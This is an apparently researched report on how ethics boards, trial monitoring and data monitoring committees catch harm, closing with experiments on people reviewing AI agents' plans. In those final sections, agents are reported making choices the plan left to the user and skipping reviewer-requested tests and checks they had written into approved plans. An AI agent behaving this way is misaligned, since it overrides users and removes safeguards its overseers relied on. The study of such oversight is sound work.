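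Nobody can calculate a current national average from official data because the protocol counts are unreliable. Boards report their own numbers to a federal registry. GAO found that 96 organisations, which ran 301 boards in total, had each entered the same number for all their boards. One organisation with eight boards had entered their combined total for each board, so the registry counted every protocol eight times. HHS's research protection office told GAO that it did not verify the figures.

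Inspectors also visit few of the boards that review the most research. Independent boards reviewed 48% of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, while mergers reduced their number. GAO reports that the drug regulator later found that independent boards made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024, and that the regulator now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

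People who work with boards complain of overload. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, Noronha, Cherian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers and 136 ethics committee members with experience of multi-site trials. About half of each group said limited resources hindered effective review and monitoring. Delays caused by high workload were a problem for 43% of the researchers but only 25% of the committee members. About a third of each group cited insufficient training or expertise.

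Respondents also rated how well committees review and monitor these trials. Among researchers, 45% chose "very effective" and 40% chose "somewhat effective", compared with 51% and 34% of committee members. Both groups were giving opinions, with no way of knowing how many injuries the committees had prevented, and the committee members were rating a system they belong to. The invitations went out through professional networks, the response rate among people contacted directly was about 12%, and Noronha and colleagues warn that the respondents may be unusually engaged.

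### The dispute over whether boards protect participants

Critics argue that ethics review has obvious drawbacks and no demonstrated benefit. Researchers wait for approval, staff fill in forms, and some useful studies may never start. Coleman and Bouësseau report that a growing number of American critics think the drawbacks outweigh any benefit to participants. They also quote a study of federal enforcement that found "a culture of red tape rather than a culture of ethics".

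The burden that review places on research is less well established than this suggests. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found burden likely in only one area, studies at several sites where each site's board reviews the same protocol. They also found no national system for gathering evidence on how review affects research. As they put it, researchers call review burdensome when it imposes demands that do not add to participants' protection. Showing that a three-month delay was a burden in this sense requires data on what the delay prevented, and those data are missing.

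Defenders reply that prevented injuries don't show up in the records. If a board lowers a dose and nobody falls ill, the study looks the same as one that was never dangerous. Review may also deter bad proposals. Coleman and Bouësseau think almost any review process would probably help in a country that has none. Researchers who must submit a protocol have a reason to write one, and those who must document consent are less likely to enrol people without asking.

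This argument explains why evidence of benefit would be hard to find, but it is not evidence of benefit, since a useless board could make the same argument. The historical record is also inconclusive. SACHRP said that the abuses that led governments to create boards seem to have become rarer, but the committee called this impression anecdotal and added that better education of investigators and greater openness in medicine might account for it.

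Comparing injuries before and after a country introduces ethics boards can make the boards look more or less effective than they are. Coleman and Bouësseau point out that adverse events might rise because researchers had begun to study more serious illnesses, where a larger possible benefit justifies more risk. They might also fall because hospitals improved. An injury in an approved study isn't necessarily a failure of review, since boards may accept reasonable risks. Evaluators need to count the injuries that a better protocol would have avoided, which requires judging each case.

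Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. The defenders' strongest argument is for having some review instead of none, because the threat of refusal can stop the worst proposals even if the board reads carelessly. Critics are most convincing when they object to additional review, such as a fifth board editing a consent form that four others have approved. Both could be right, since in the notation used earlier, H(none) − H(plan) could be large even if doubling the length of each review would prevent almost no further harm. There isn't enough evidence to estimate either effect, though the findings on repeated local review give reason to doubt that additional review prevents much harm.

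### Why nobody has run the obvious experiment

A randomised trial would remove most of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign some studies to ethics review and others to none, then count avoidable injuries in both groups. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* proposes randomised trials or studies that follow groups of participants forward in time. Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trials among the 198 articles they reviewed.

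The first obstacle is that, for most research on people in the United States and many other wealthy countries, a trial could not legally include a group without review. A trial of review is also research on people, so a board would have to approve it, which could be difficult even for a modest design. Nicholls and colleagues describe a team led by McKenzie that wanted to follow up studies after ethical approval. The team had trouble getting its own approval because it had not obtained the trial investigators' consent to look at their ethics applications.

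Serious avoidable injuries are also rare, which makes the trial very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance, the number of studies needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of studies with an avoidable serious injury, without and with review. If review cut that share from 1% to 0.5%, each group would need about 4,700 studies. If it cut the share from 5% to 2.5%, about 900 would do. Both pairs of rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Counting milder harms would make the trial smaller, but it would then say less about the injuries that people most want boards to prevent.

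Deterrence complicates the design further. If researchers write their protocols expecting review, and the trial then exempts half of them at random, any improvements they made because they expected review would be equally present in both groups, so the trial would measure only the effect of the boards' corrections. To measure deterrence as well, the organisers would have to exempt whole institutions, perhaps for years, and tell them in advance. They would need many institutions, and the exempt ones might attract the riskiest projects.

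Trials that compare two forms of review avoid the legal problem. One group of protocols could go to a single board and another to a board at each site, or half the boards could use a checklist of physical risks before they discuss the consent form. Such trials could show which form of review catches more risks, and whether reviewers catch even more when they have more time. The United States missed a chance to make such a comparison in 2020, when HHS began requiring a single board for studies it supported at several institutions. HHS could have introduced the rule at randomly chosen institutions first and compared them with the rest.

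A team testing plan review on agents faces few of these obstacles. It can give the same agent the same task on copies of the same files, with and without a reviewer, and count what the agent destroys in each case.

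## What monitoring during a study and auditing afterward catch

Nobody has randomly assigned studies to ethics review or no review, but several research teams have randomly assigned hospitals to more or less monitoring. In those experiments, frequent visits to hospitals, the most expensive kind of monitoring, turned up many errors, mostly in paperwork, but seemed to prevent few. Committees that compare how the groups in a trial are faring can find dangers that no visit would reveal, but only after some participants have been harmed.

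### How each check works

A monitor who visits a hospital or clinic can check consent forms and medical records, inspect the pharmacy, and watch staff at work. *Adapting international clinical trials during COVID-19 and beyond* describes a team that replaced most visits with remote checks but found it extremely difficult to replace watching procedures in real time.

In central monitoring, staff at a coordinating centre analyse the data from all the sites without travelling to them. They look for odd patterns, such as a hospital that reports far fewer serious illnesses than the others. A visitor to that hospital might notice nothing wrong, because the pattern appears only in comparison with other sites. Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring in practice*, surveyed British academic trials units and found that 36 of 37 used central monitoring to guide or supplement visits.

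Investigators also report serious adverse events, such as deaths and unplanned hospital admissions, as they happen. One report rarely shows whether the treatment caused the event, but it can be enough to halt a study. The protocol for *Continuous vs intermittent Non-Invasive blood pressure MONitoring in preventing postoperative organ failure* requires the study to be suspended if there is reasonable doubt about participants' safety, until the ethics board allows it to resume. A data monitoring committee has more evidence than single reports provide, because it sees the outcomes in each treatment group while the trial is running, which investigators usually don't.

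The ethics board's continuing review relies on investigators' reports, so it misses whatever they leave out. Government inspectors check the records themselves but visit few sites. In 2007 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the Food and Drug Administration had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

A board doesn't always know which of these checks will follow its approval. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols, cites studies in which 13% to 76% of protocols addressed trial monitoring.

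### Trials of more and less monitoring

*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, covers eight studies that compared ways of monitoring. Some studies counted the problems that monitors found, so a higher number could mean better monitoring, while others counted the problems that remained afterward, so a lower number was better. Only a count of the remaining problems can show whether monitoring leaves a trial with fewer of them.

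*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of ADAMON, a study that counted the problems that remained after monitoring. The study randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 clinical trials to one of two monitoring regimes. At 104 sites, monitors checked every patient's data against the medical records. They visited the other 109 less often and concentrated on key data and on sites with noticeable problems. Auditors who did not know which regime a site had followed then examined the files of 1,618 patients.

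The auditors found at least one major problem in 64.2% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the others. Because the two groups contained different mixes of trials, Brosteanu and colleagues compared sites within each trial, using the logit scale:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Switching to lighter monitoring barely changed the logit of p, where p is the share of patients with a major problem. The change was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. The upper end of that interval is the worst plausible case for lighter monitoring. In that case, if extensive monitoring left major problems in 50% of patients, lighter monitoring would leave them in 58.2%. Extensive monitoring might therefore spare at most about 8 patients in 100 a major problem, and it took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

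Monitoring visits led to corrections. Of the 432 consent problems that monitors reported, 298 had been resolved by the time of the audit. But patients who joined late in a trial had about as many problems as those who joined early, so staff don't seem to have learned to avoid the errors. The extra visits may have helped most with safety reports. Auditors found 23 unreported serious adverse events among 755 patients under extensive monitoring, and 50 among 863 under lighter monitoring. This comparison is unadjusted and addresses a secondary question, but it bears more directly on danger to patients than most of what the auditors counted.

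A French study, OPTIMON, gave a less reassuring result, which Klatte (2022) reports in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*. The team randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies to full monitoring or to monitoring scaled to each study's risk. Major problems remained in 34% of participants under full monitoring and 40% under scaled monitoring. The results could not rule out a gap larger than the team had decided in advance to accept. The biggest difference was in breaches of the entry criteria, which affected 6% of participants under full monitoring and 12% under scaled monitoring. These breaches can be serious because a person who should not be in a trial may receive a drug that is too dangerous for them. Full monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much.

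When Cochrane pooled the ADAMON and OPTIMON trials, the risk of a remaining major problem was 1.03 times as high with lighter monitoring. The confidence interval was 0.81 to 1.33, so the risk could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth lower to a third higher.

The START trial, an international study of HIV treatment, tested whether visiting sites adds anything to cheaper checks. All its sites had central monitoring, and local staff reviewed their own records twice a year. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (2020), researchers randomly assigned 99 sites to receive annual visits as well and 97 to receive none. They recorded a problem for 6.4% of participants at visited sites and 3.8% at the others. Visited sites had more participants who did not meet the entry criteria (12 versus 1) and more whose serious illnesses had gone unreported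 for over six months (34 versus 19). Consent problems were the most common, but according to Klatte, follow-up found no one without proper consent.

The visits cost just over US$2 million. They turned up problems for about 55 more participants than the rate at unvisited sites would predict, or about $37,000 per extra participant. The START researchers judged that the visits were of limited value to the trial.

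The TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), tested whether monitors could make fewer visits by using warning signs to choose which sites to visit. Trial staff in three cancer trials scored each site on signs such as late data and protocol deviations. Monitors then visited 42 high-scoring sites and 42 similar low-scoring sites. They found a new major or critical problem on 88.1% of visits to high-scoring sites and 81.0% of visits to low-scoring sites, so the warning signs barely separated the two groups.

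Much of this overlap came from re-consent, where participants sign a new form after an update to the safety information. Without those findings, the figures were clearly different, at 85.7% and 59.5%. This second analysis deserves some weight because a blinded committee recommended it before anyone saw the results. But the low-scoring sites still had many problems, which an organisation that visited only the high-scoring sites would have missed. Stenning and colleagues found no serious safety problem that extended across a whole trial.

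Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, had better results with statistical warning signs. A senior monitor found problems at 11 of 12 sites flagged using statistics, but at only 2 of 9 other sites that staff in the same countries had picked as potentially problematic. The result is promising but tentative, because it comes from only 21 sites in a single trial.

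| Study | Comparison | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Extensive or lighter visits | Patients with a major problem left | 64.2% or 59.2% |
| OPTIMON | Full or risk-scaled monitoring | Participants with a major problem left | 34% or 40% |
| START | Annual visits or none | Participants with a problem found | 6.4% or 3.8% |
| TEMPER | High-scoring or low-scoring sites | Visits with a new major or critical problem | 88.1% or 81.0% |
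| Knott and colleagues | Sites picked by statistics or by staff | Sites with a problem found | 11 of 12 or 2 of 9 |

Checking less data can cost more than it saves. In a French study that Klatte describes, monitors verified only the key data for 126 participants instead of all of it. This saved €5,841 in monitors' time, but the unchecked data led to more queries later, which cost €8,922 to answer.

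Other evidence on central monitoring is harder to interpret. *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?* reports that the vast majority of sites flagged by central indicators later improved on those indicators. Some of them would have improved anyway, because sites get flagged when their figures are unusually bad, and such figures tend to move back towards the average.

These studies provide little evidence about the most dangerous trials. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials because the lighter regime would have been almost as intensive as the extensive one for them. The results support cutting back routine visits in low- and moderate-risk trials that keep some central checks, but not dropping monitoring altogether, which none of these studies tried.

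### How often studies depart from their protocols

Before ADAMON, Brosteanu and colleagues expected auditors to find a major problem in 5% to 10% of patients. Auditors found one in 61.6% of patients, with rates ranging from 18% to 99% across trials. All of these trials had binding protocols, monitors and trained staff.

In ADAMON, a "major" problem meant a breach of the rules on consent, entry criteria, treatment, measurement of results or safety reports. Many of these breaches endangered nobody. The table sorts the most common kinds by how they could hurt someone. The counts come from the audits, and the last column is a judgement based on the auditors' descriptions.

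| Departure | Findings | Possible danger to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Consent signature undated, dated late or dated by someone else | 180 | Little, if the person understood and agreed |
| Measurement for entry missing, late or out of range | 175 | The treatment may be unsafe for that person |
| Rule for changing the treatment ignored | 227 | Too much or too little treatment |
| Test that would trigger such a change missing or late | 166 | Staff may miss a warning sign |
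| Relevant deviation in dose | 90 | Too much or too little treatment |
| Serious adverse event not reported | 73 | Others may continue on a harmful treatment |
| Serious adverse event reported late | 217 | The same, for a shorter time |
| Trial outcome not measured, or measured badly or off schedule | 344 | Usually little, though the results become less reliable |

The findings that most clearly put patients at risk are ignored treatment rules, missing tests, wrong doses and unreported events, which make up 556 of the 2,456 findings (23%). Even these may not have caused harm. A nurse who skips a blood count before the next round of chemotherapy puts the patient at risk, but most patients might have had normal counts. The audits did not record how many people fell ill as a result.

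*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined monitoring visits to 43 academic studies. Findings about patients' safety were rare, and each documented finding of any kind cost US$166.

ADAMON's figures show that legal force alone does not make people follow a written plan. They don't measure binding (b), the share of a reviewer's objections that take effect, because presumably the investigators wrote most of the broken rules themselves and a board did not add them.

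Part of the fault lay in the protocols. While preparing the audits, Brosteanu and colleagues found rules that were needlessly complicated, sometimes ambiguous, or so specific that they clashed with a hospital's normal practice. They concluded that monitoring cannot make up for a badly designed protocol. A board that asked whether busy staff could follow each rule might prevent more departures from the protocol than a monitor who records them later, although ADAMON did not test this.

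Researchers also depart from protocols when they publish, and no site visit during the trial will catch that. In 2004, Chan and colleagues compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, researchers changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main result that a trial is designed to measure. Researchers also reported harms less completely than benefits. Such changes come too late to injure the participants, but they can mislead doctors about a treatment's dangers and so may hurt later patients. Some trials can't be checked this way because their results aren't available. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* followed 347 trials that ethics boards in four countries approved in 2016 and found no available results for 20.5% of them.

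### When the results reveal the danger

The START trial is also a clear case of a harm that nobody could have identified from the protocol. It enrolled people with HIV whose immune systems were still fairly strong, with more than 500 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks) per cubic millimetre of blood. Half started treatment at once, and the other half waited until their count fell to 350 or they developed AIDS. Waiting was ordinary practice at the time, and the World Health Organization recommended treatment only for people with counts below 500. Earlier studies had suggested that early treatment was better, but none of that evidence came from randomised trials, according to POZ, a magazine about HIV.

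In May 2015, the data monitoring committee reviewed the results collected up to March. Among those told to delay treatment, 86 people had died or developed AIDS or another serious illness, compared with 41 in the similarly sized group that had started treatment immediately. The committee recommended offering treatment to everyone in the trial, and the World Health Organization soon began recommending treatment for all.

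An ethics board could have seen in advance that waiting might be harmful, since the trial was testing exactly that, but it could not have known whether it was. A monitor visiting sites could not have found out either, because each illness would have looked like one more illness in a person with HIV. The danger showed only when two groups of over 2,000 people were compared. The visits did find serious illnesses that sites had been slow to report, which allowed the committee to count them.

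Committees need rules for when a difference is large enough to act on. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a surgical trial for bowel cancer that has spread, with reviews scheduled after 80, 160 and 240 patients have finished treatment. The trial ends after the first review if the rate of major complications is at least 20% higher in the experimental group. At the later reviews, the committee advises the trial's leaders, who must tell the ethics board if they don't follow the advice.

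The more often a committee checks the data, the more likely it is to see a difference that arose by chance. If two treatments are equally good and a committee compares them at the usual 5% threshold on five evenly spaced occasions, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Many trials therefore require stronger evidence to stop early than to draw a conclusion at the end, so if a treatment is harmful, more people receive it before the committee acts.

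A trial of a way to reopen collapsed lungs in patients on ventilators shows how many people can be harmed while a monitoring committee waits for strong evidence. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* trial set the committee's first review for when about a third of the patients had joined. By then 172 had died, though many of them would have died under either treatment. To conclude that the new method was harmful, the committee needed a difference in deaths with a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 1% of the time. The trial ran to its end, and in 2017 its investigators reported that 55.3% of patients given the new method had died within 28 days, compared with 49.3% of the others. If the method caused that difference, it killed about 30 of the 501 people who received it. The final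 p-value was 0.041, so even the complete results would not have met the rule for stopping.

Slow harms are even harder to catch. *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, a 1993 paper on cancer trials, notes that committees must decide mainly on early outcomes, such as short-term side effects, because late ones have not happened yet. Members must also judge whether a result will convince other doctors. One member interviewed for *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* defended a large heart attack trial that went ahead after earlier trials had already pointed to the answer, because hardly anyone was using the treatment. A committee that stops a trial too soon may protect its participants but harm later patients by leaving doctors unconvinced.

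### How often trials stop because of harm

Clinical trials often end early, but seldom because of harm. *Premature Discontinuation of Prospective Clinical Studies Approved by a Research Ethics Committee* followed randomised trials from approval, and *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States* used a public registry.

| Trials | Number | Ended early | Ended for harm | Harm, as a share of all trials |
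|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials approved in Freiburg, Germany | 306 | 78 | 7 | 2.3% |
| Randomised trials approved in Switzerland or Canada | 711 | 175 | 17 | 2.4% |
| US cancer trials | 8,687 | 1,975 | About 91 | 1.0% |

Difficulty finding participants ended far more trials than harm did. In Freiburg, it ended 28 of the 78 trials that stopped early, while another 16 stopped because they were unlikely to show anything useful and 6 because the treatment was already a clear success. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports a similar pattern among 367 terminated trials at German and Californian medical centres, where low recruitment ended 48% of the trials and evidence of harm ended 4%.

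These figures cover every trial that stopped for harm, whoever made the decision, so they do not measure the effect of committees alone. There is little evidence on that effect. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 682 halted trials in children. Of the trials with a committee, 15.7% had stopped because of their own data, compared with 7.3% of those without one. Committees may have spotted more problems, but larger trials are more likely to have a committee and also produce more data that could justify stopping.

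One or two trials in a hundred stop for harm, which suggests how often a danger emerges that was not clear enough beforehand to prevent approval. The figure is probably low, because it excludes trials that continue after the sponsor responds to harm by lowering a dose or excluding people at high risk.

### What each stage can see, how late and at what cost

| Check | What it can reveal | How late | Cost, where known |
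|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board review | Dangers evident from the protocol and existing knowledge | Before anyone takes part | Often weeks of waiting |
| Site visits | Ineligible participants, wrong doses, missing consent and unreported events at one site | Up to a year in START | About $4,300 a visit in START |
| Central monitoring | Sites whose data look unusual | Days to months after staff enter the data | No separate figure in these studies |
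| Data monitoring committee | Differences in outcome between treatment groups | After enough people have been hurt or helped | No figure in these studies |
| Audit | Departures that can still be found in the records | Usually after treatment | 2.6 hours per patient in ADAMON |

Most of what the later checks reveal did not exist when the board met. Nobody reading a protocol can foresee that a nurse will skip a blood test in the second year, or that people who wait for HIV drugs will fall ill twice as often. Visibility (v) of these dangers is therefore zero during advance review.

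A monitoring committee may fail to protect anyone when the harm is immediate, as in the 2006 trial of the drug TGN1412, when staff dosed six volunteers minutes apart. Advance review is the only one of these checks that can protect the first participant. A review board can also make the later checks more effective by requiring a pause between the first few doses or an earlier look at the results.

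The eight studies in Cochrane's review each compared ways of monitoring trials that were already under way. All the participants had whatever protection the boards' advance review had given them, so none of the studies compares advance review with monitoring. None tested a board's continuing review or a regulator's inspections either. A hospital deciding whether to pay for another hour of its board's time or another site visit has no trial evidence on which would prevent more harm.

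## Experiments in which people review an agent's plan

No experiment on ethics boards has compared work done with and without advance review, but this comparison is much easier to run on AI agents. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a version of it with 248 people and a simulated assistant. Letting people edit the assistant's plans did not reliably change how often it got tasks right, and people rarely noticed when a plan was flawed. Two experiments from 2026 tested better ways to present and edit plans, and one of them checked whether reviewers' requests were carried out in the finished code. None of the three experiments counted harm, so they are evidence only about single links in the chain, mainly detection (d) and binding (b).

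### Six errands for a simulated assistant

In a study by He and colleagues, every participant received the same six errands. For each one, an agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to a banking tool. The tools were simulated, so no money moved.

Three of the plans had flaws. In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one main step, but the agent took only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number from its last five digits. The TV repair plan ended with a step to notify the user, which none of the tools could do. The agent sent the repair request a second time instead.

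The participants were in four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group left everything to the agent, one could correct or replace each action as it came up, one could edit the plan before the agent started, and one could do both. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct result.

| Errand | Flaw in the plan | Agent alone | People control actions | People edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
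| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to find the card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Last step matches no tool | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

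The averages do not differ reliably. Editing the plan clearly helped only with the currency errand, and even there only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions done. Editing made the results worse for the alarms, where the plan was already correct.

The researchers also graded every plan from 1 to 5. Editing lowered the average grade from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7, depending on whether people also controlled the actions. It raised the grade of the currency plan from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, but lowered the grades of all three correct plans and of the repair plan. Participants used the delete-step button 394 times and the add-step button 183 times. The formula v × d × b counts only the harms that reviewers prevent, so an organisation would have to subtract any that they introduce.

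### Whether people could tell good plans from bad

In the study by He and colleagues, participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with the top grade or distrusted a plan with a lower grade. Between 3% and 27% of answers were calibrated for the three flawed plans, depending on the errand and the group, compared with 75% to 97% for the three correct plans.

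Someone who trusts every plan scores 100% on the correct plans and 0% on the flawed ones, so the high scores on correct plans don't show that people recognised good plans. A better test is whether people distrusted flawed plans more often than correct ones. The 127 people who could not edit the plans all judged the agent's original versions. Averaged across their two groups, the published rates of distrust were 12.7% for both flawed and correct plans, so their answers gave no indication of which plans were flawed.

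If the reviewer in the earlier worked example objected to both dangerous and harmless plans at this rate, review would prevent about 0.6 of the 10 harms instead of 2.9, and the reviewer would raise about 126 needless objections instead of 99.

People who reported more expertise with language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at judging its plans. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

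These results probably understate how well reviewers would spot an obviously destructive step. All three flaws concerned what the software could do. Reviewers who had forgotten the tutorial's rule that each main step becomes one action would see nothing wrong with the currency plan. No such rule is needed to see that step 4 of the plan for tidying the shared drive deletes files.

The trust score also measures agreement with the graders rather than how well people predicted the outcome. The credit card plan got a middling grade but worked 78% of the time when the agent acted alone, so trusting it was reasonable. All three flawed plans were for errands that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the experiment can't show whether higher stakes made anyone read more carefully.

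### A correct plan and a wrong result

The plan for the trip to Japan received the top grade, but the task almost always went wrong. The user wanted to visit a list of sights in a week, with the deer park in Nara on 4 October. Under the plan, the agent would draw up itineraries and ask the user to choose one. Instead, the agent usually chose an itinerary itself, often one that did not match the request, and then booked hotels for it.

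The agent made a choice that the plan had reserved for the user, which is both plan–execution divergence and overreach. Of the people who could not edit the plan, 81% trusted it, and the graders would have agreed with them. Nobody could have found the problem by reading the plan more carefully, and editing it did not help. Letting people control each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, a statistically reliable gain, but most of them still got a wrong result.

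The currency errand failed in the opposite way. Control over the agent's actions could not fix it, because nobody could add a missing step once the agent had started. The two errands illustrate the earlier inference that plan review and action approval miss different problems, but one errand of each kind cannot show how often both would miss the same problem.

A good plan did not guarantee a correct result on the other errands either. Of 717 runs in which the final plan had the top grade, 235 ended with a wrong result. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right tool but gave it a wrong detail. In nearly all the other failures, it produced no usable action.

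The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind the models now in use. Current agents would probably fail far less often on errands like these, so the success rates are a poor guide to their performance. The findings about reviewers should remain more relevant. If anything, flaws could now be harder to notice, because newer models write more polished plans with fewer flaws.

### Developers with a plan laid out for review

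Felder and colleagues tested whether people review a plan better when it is designed to be reviewed. In their system, Waypoint, the agent must do one of three things for each important assumption: give its evidence, say how it will test the assumption, or say what follows if the assumption is false. It must also list what it could not inspect, explain unusual decisions and attach checks to each phase of the work. Reviewers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or edit the text.

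Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. One was a trash folder for recovering deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange bookmarks by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. They worked on each plan until they believed the agent could carry it out reliably without them.

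Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan modes, including the time the agents spent on revisions. Developers made 83 comments and requests with Waypoint and 54 without it.

| What the developer did | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrected or added required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
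| Constrained how the agent would build the feature | 7 | 6 |
| Asked a question | 11 | 17 |
| Asked for more detail | 3 | 8 |
| Asked for a change in presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Steered the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Endorsed part of the plan | 0 | 8 |

The first three rows cover requests that could change the software or how the agent checks it. Developers made 41 of these with Waypoint and 20 without it. In both conditions, they made about one such request for every seven minutes of review. Waypoint may therefore have worked mainly by getting people to review the plan for longer. Asking developers to spend 18 minutes reviewing an ordinary plan would test this, but the experiment had no such group.

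In 7 of the 32 sessions, the developer made no comments or requests. The developer may have read the plan carelessly, or the plan may have needed no changes. Felder and colleagues planted no errors, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations. For the same reason, more requests don't show that developers caught a larger share of the problems.

Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes. Their average agreement that they would do so was 3.88 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38 without Waypoint. Their scores on a short quiz, which they answered from memory, did not differ significantly. But only one of the three questions was about the plan, and the others were about the existing code, so with 16 people the quiz could easily have missed a real gain in understanding. When asked directly, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had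 given them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and performance among people who looked for errors in the record of an agent's actions. A display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

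People's preferences also may not show which plans are good. Felder and colleagues cite research by Balepur and colleagues in which people did not reliably prefer the plans that helped them complete a task.

### From the reviewer's request to the finished code

After the sessions, agents carried out all 32 plans with no one watching. Felder and colleagues then checked the code, the test results and the record of the agent's actions for each of the 51 requests about behaviour, construction or testing that had made it into the accepted plans. The agents had fulfilled 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes.

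Almost all the failures to make requested changes came after the plans were accepted. Only two of the developers' comments and requests asked for a change that never reached the accepted plan. The agents wrote the other changes into the plans but then did not carry out some of them.

Six of the seven commitments broken under the ordinary plan modes concerned tests, final checks or working in small stages. One developer had asked the agent to compare the result with every requirement in the original ticket. The plan included that comparison, but the agent never made it. The seventh was about how to write the code. A developer wanted one shared module so that the agent would not have to change 83 places in the code individually. The agent created the module, used it in one place and changed the rest individually, across 34 files.

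The skipped checks matter most for safety. A reviewer might approve a risky step only because the plan includes testing it on a copy first. If the agent skips the test, it takes the risky step without the safeguard the reviewer relied on.

Waypoint's plans had better results, but the agent still made mistakes. In one case, it built the server side of the restore feature but left out the part of the interface that users needed. In another, it ordered a list using a method the plan had explicitly ruled out.

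If agents kept safety commitments at these rates, an increase from 11 of 18 to 31 of 33 would raise the harms prevented in the worked example from 2.2 to 3.4 of 10. That gain is uncertain because the commitments came from only 13 developers, so one careless run could break several at once. The two sets also contained different kinds of request, and Felder and colleagues, who built Waypoint, also judged whether the agents had kept each commitment.

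Waypoint also instructs the agent to pass each check and record the evidence while it works, so the improvement may come from those instructions and have little to do with how anyone reviewed the plan. The instructions don't stop the agent from departing from the plan, so approval in Waypoint is still not binding in the sense defined earlier. But they may be a cheap way to get agents to keep more of what reviewers ask for. The average run took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 with Waypoint, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without it.

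Someone would still need to audit the records that agents left. Waypoint's plans contained 210 checks. Agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence, but the other 49 needed human judgement, which nobody provided. Ordinary tests were not a substitute for an audit, because one agent using an ordinary plan mode passed every test of the required behaviour even though it stopped after the server-side work and omitted the planned web and mobile changes.

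### Repairing plans with errors in them

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 volunteers at an industrial research laboratory to revise plans that could contain errors, so the participants knew they were supposed to fix something. Each plan was a diagram that divided a question among several specialised agents, such as one that searched the web and one that did arithmetic. The questions included the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books and the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. Participants could run all or part of a plan while repairing it.

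Each person answered four questions with basic editing tools and four with a more advanced set, which could rewrite a selected part of the plan or merge and split steps automatically. They got 71.2% of the answers right with the basic tools and 63.5% with the advanced ones. The difference is four answers out of 52, too small to show that the advanced tools lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that they helped.

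The finished plans contained nearly all the essential steps, scoring 2.9 out of 3 with the basic tools and 2.8 with the advanced ones. Yet about a third of the final answers were wrong, so, as with the trip to Japan, a plan that looked complete was weak evidence of a correct result.

Participants became less careful over sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. They checked intermediate results early on, but later accepted plausible outputs without checking as they grew tired and came to trust the automatic edits. These participants described themselves as likely to verify what a language model told them.

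Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect a plan thoroughly before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to fix it. That works well for counting chapters, but a plan that deletes files is safe to run early only on a copy of the files, because the first failure may be the harm the review was meant to prevent.

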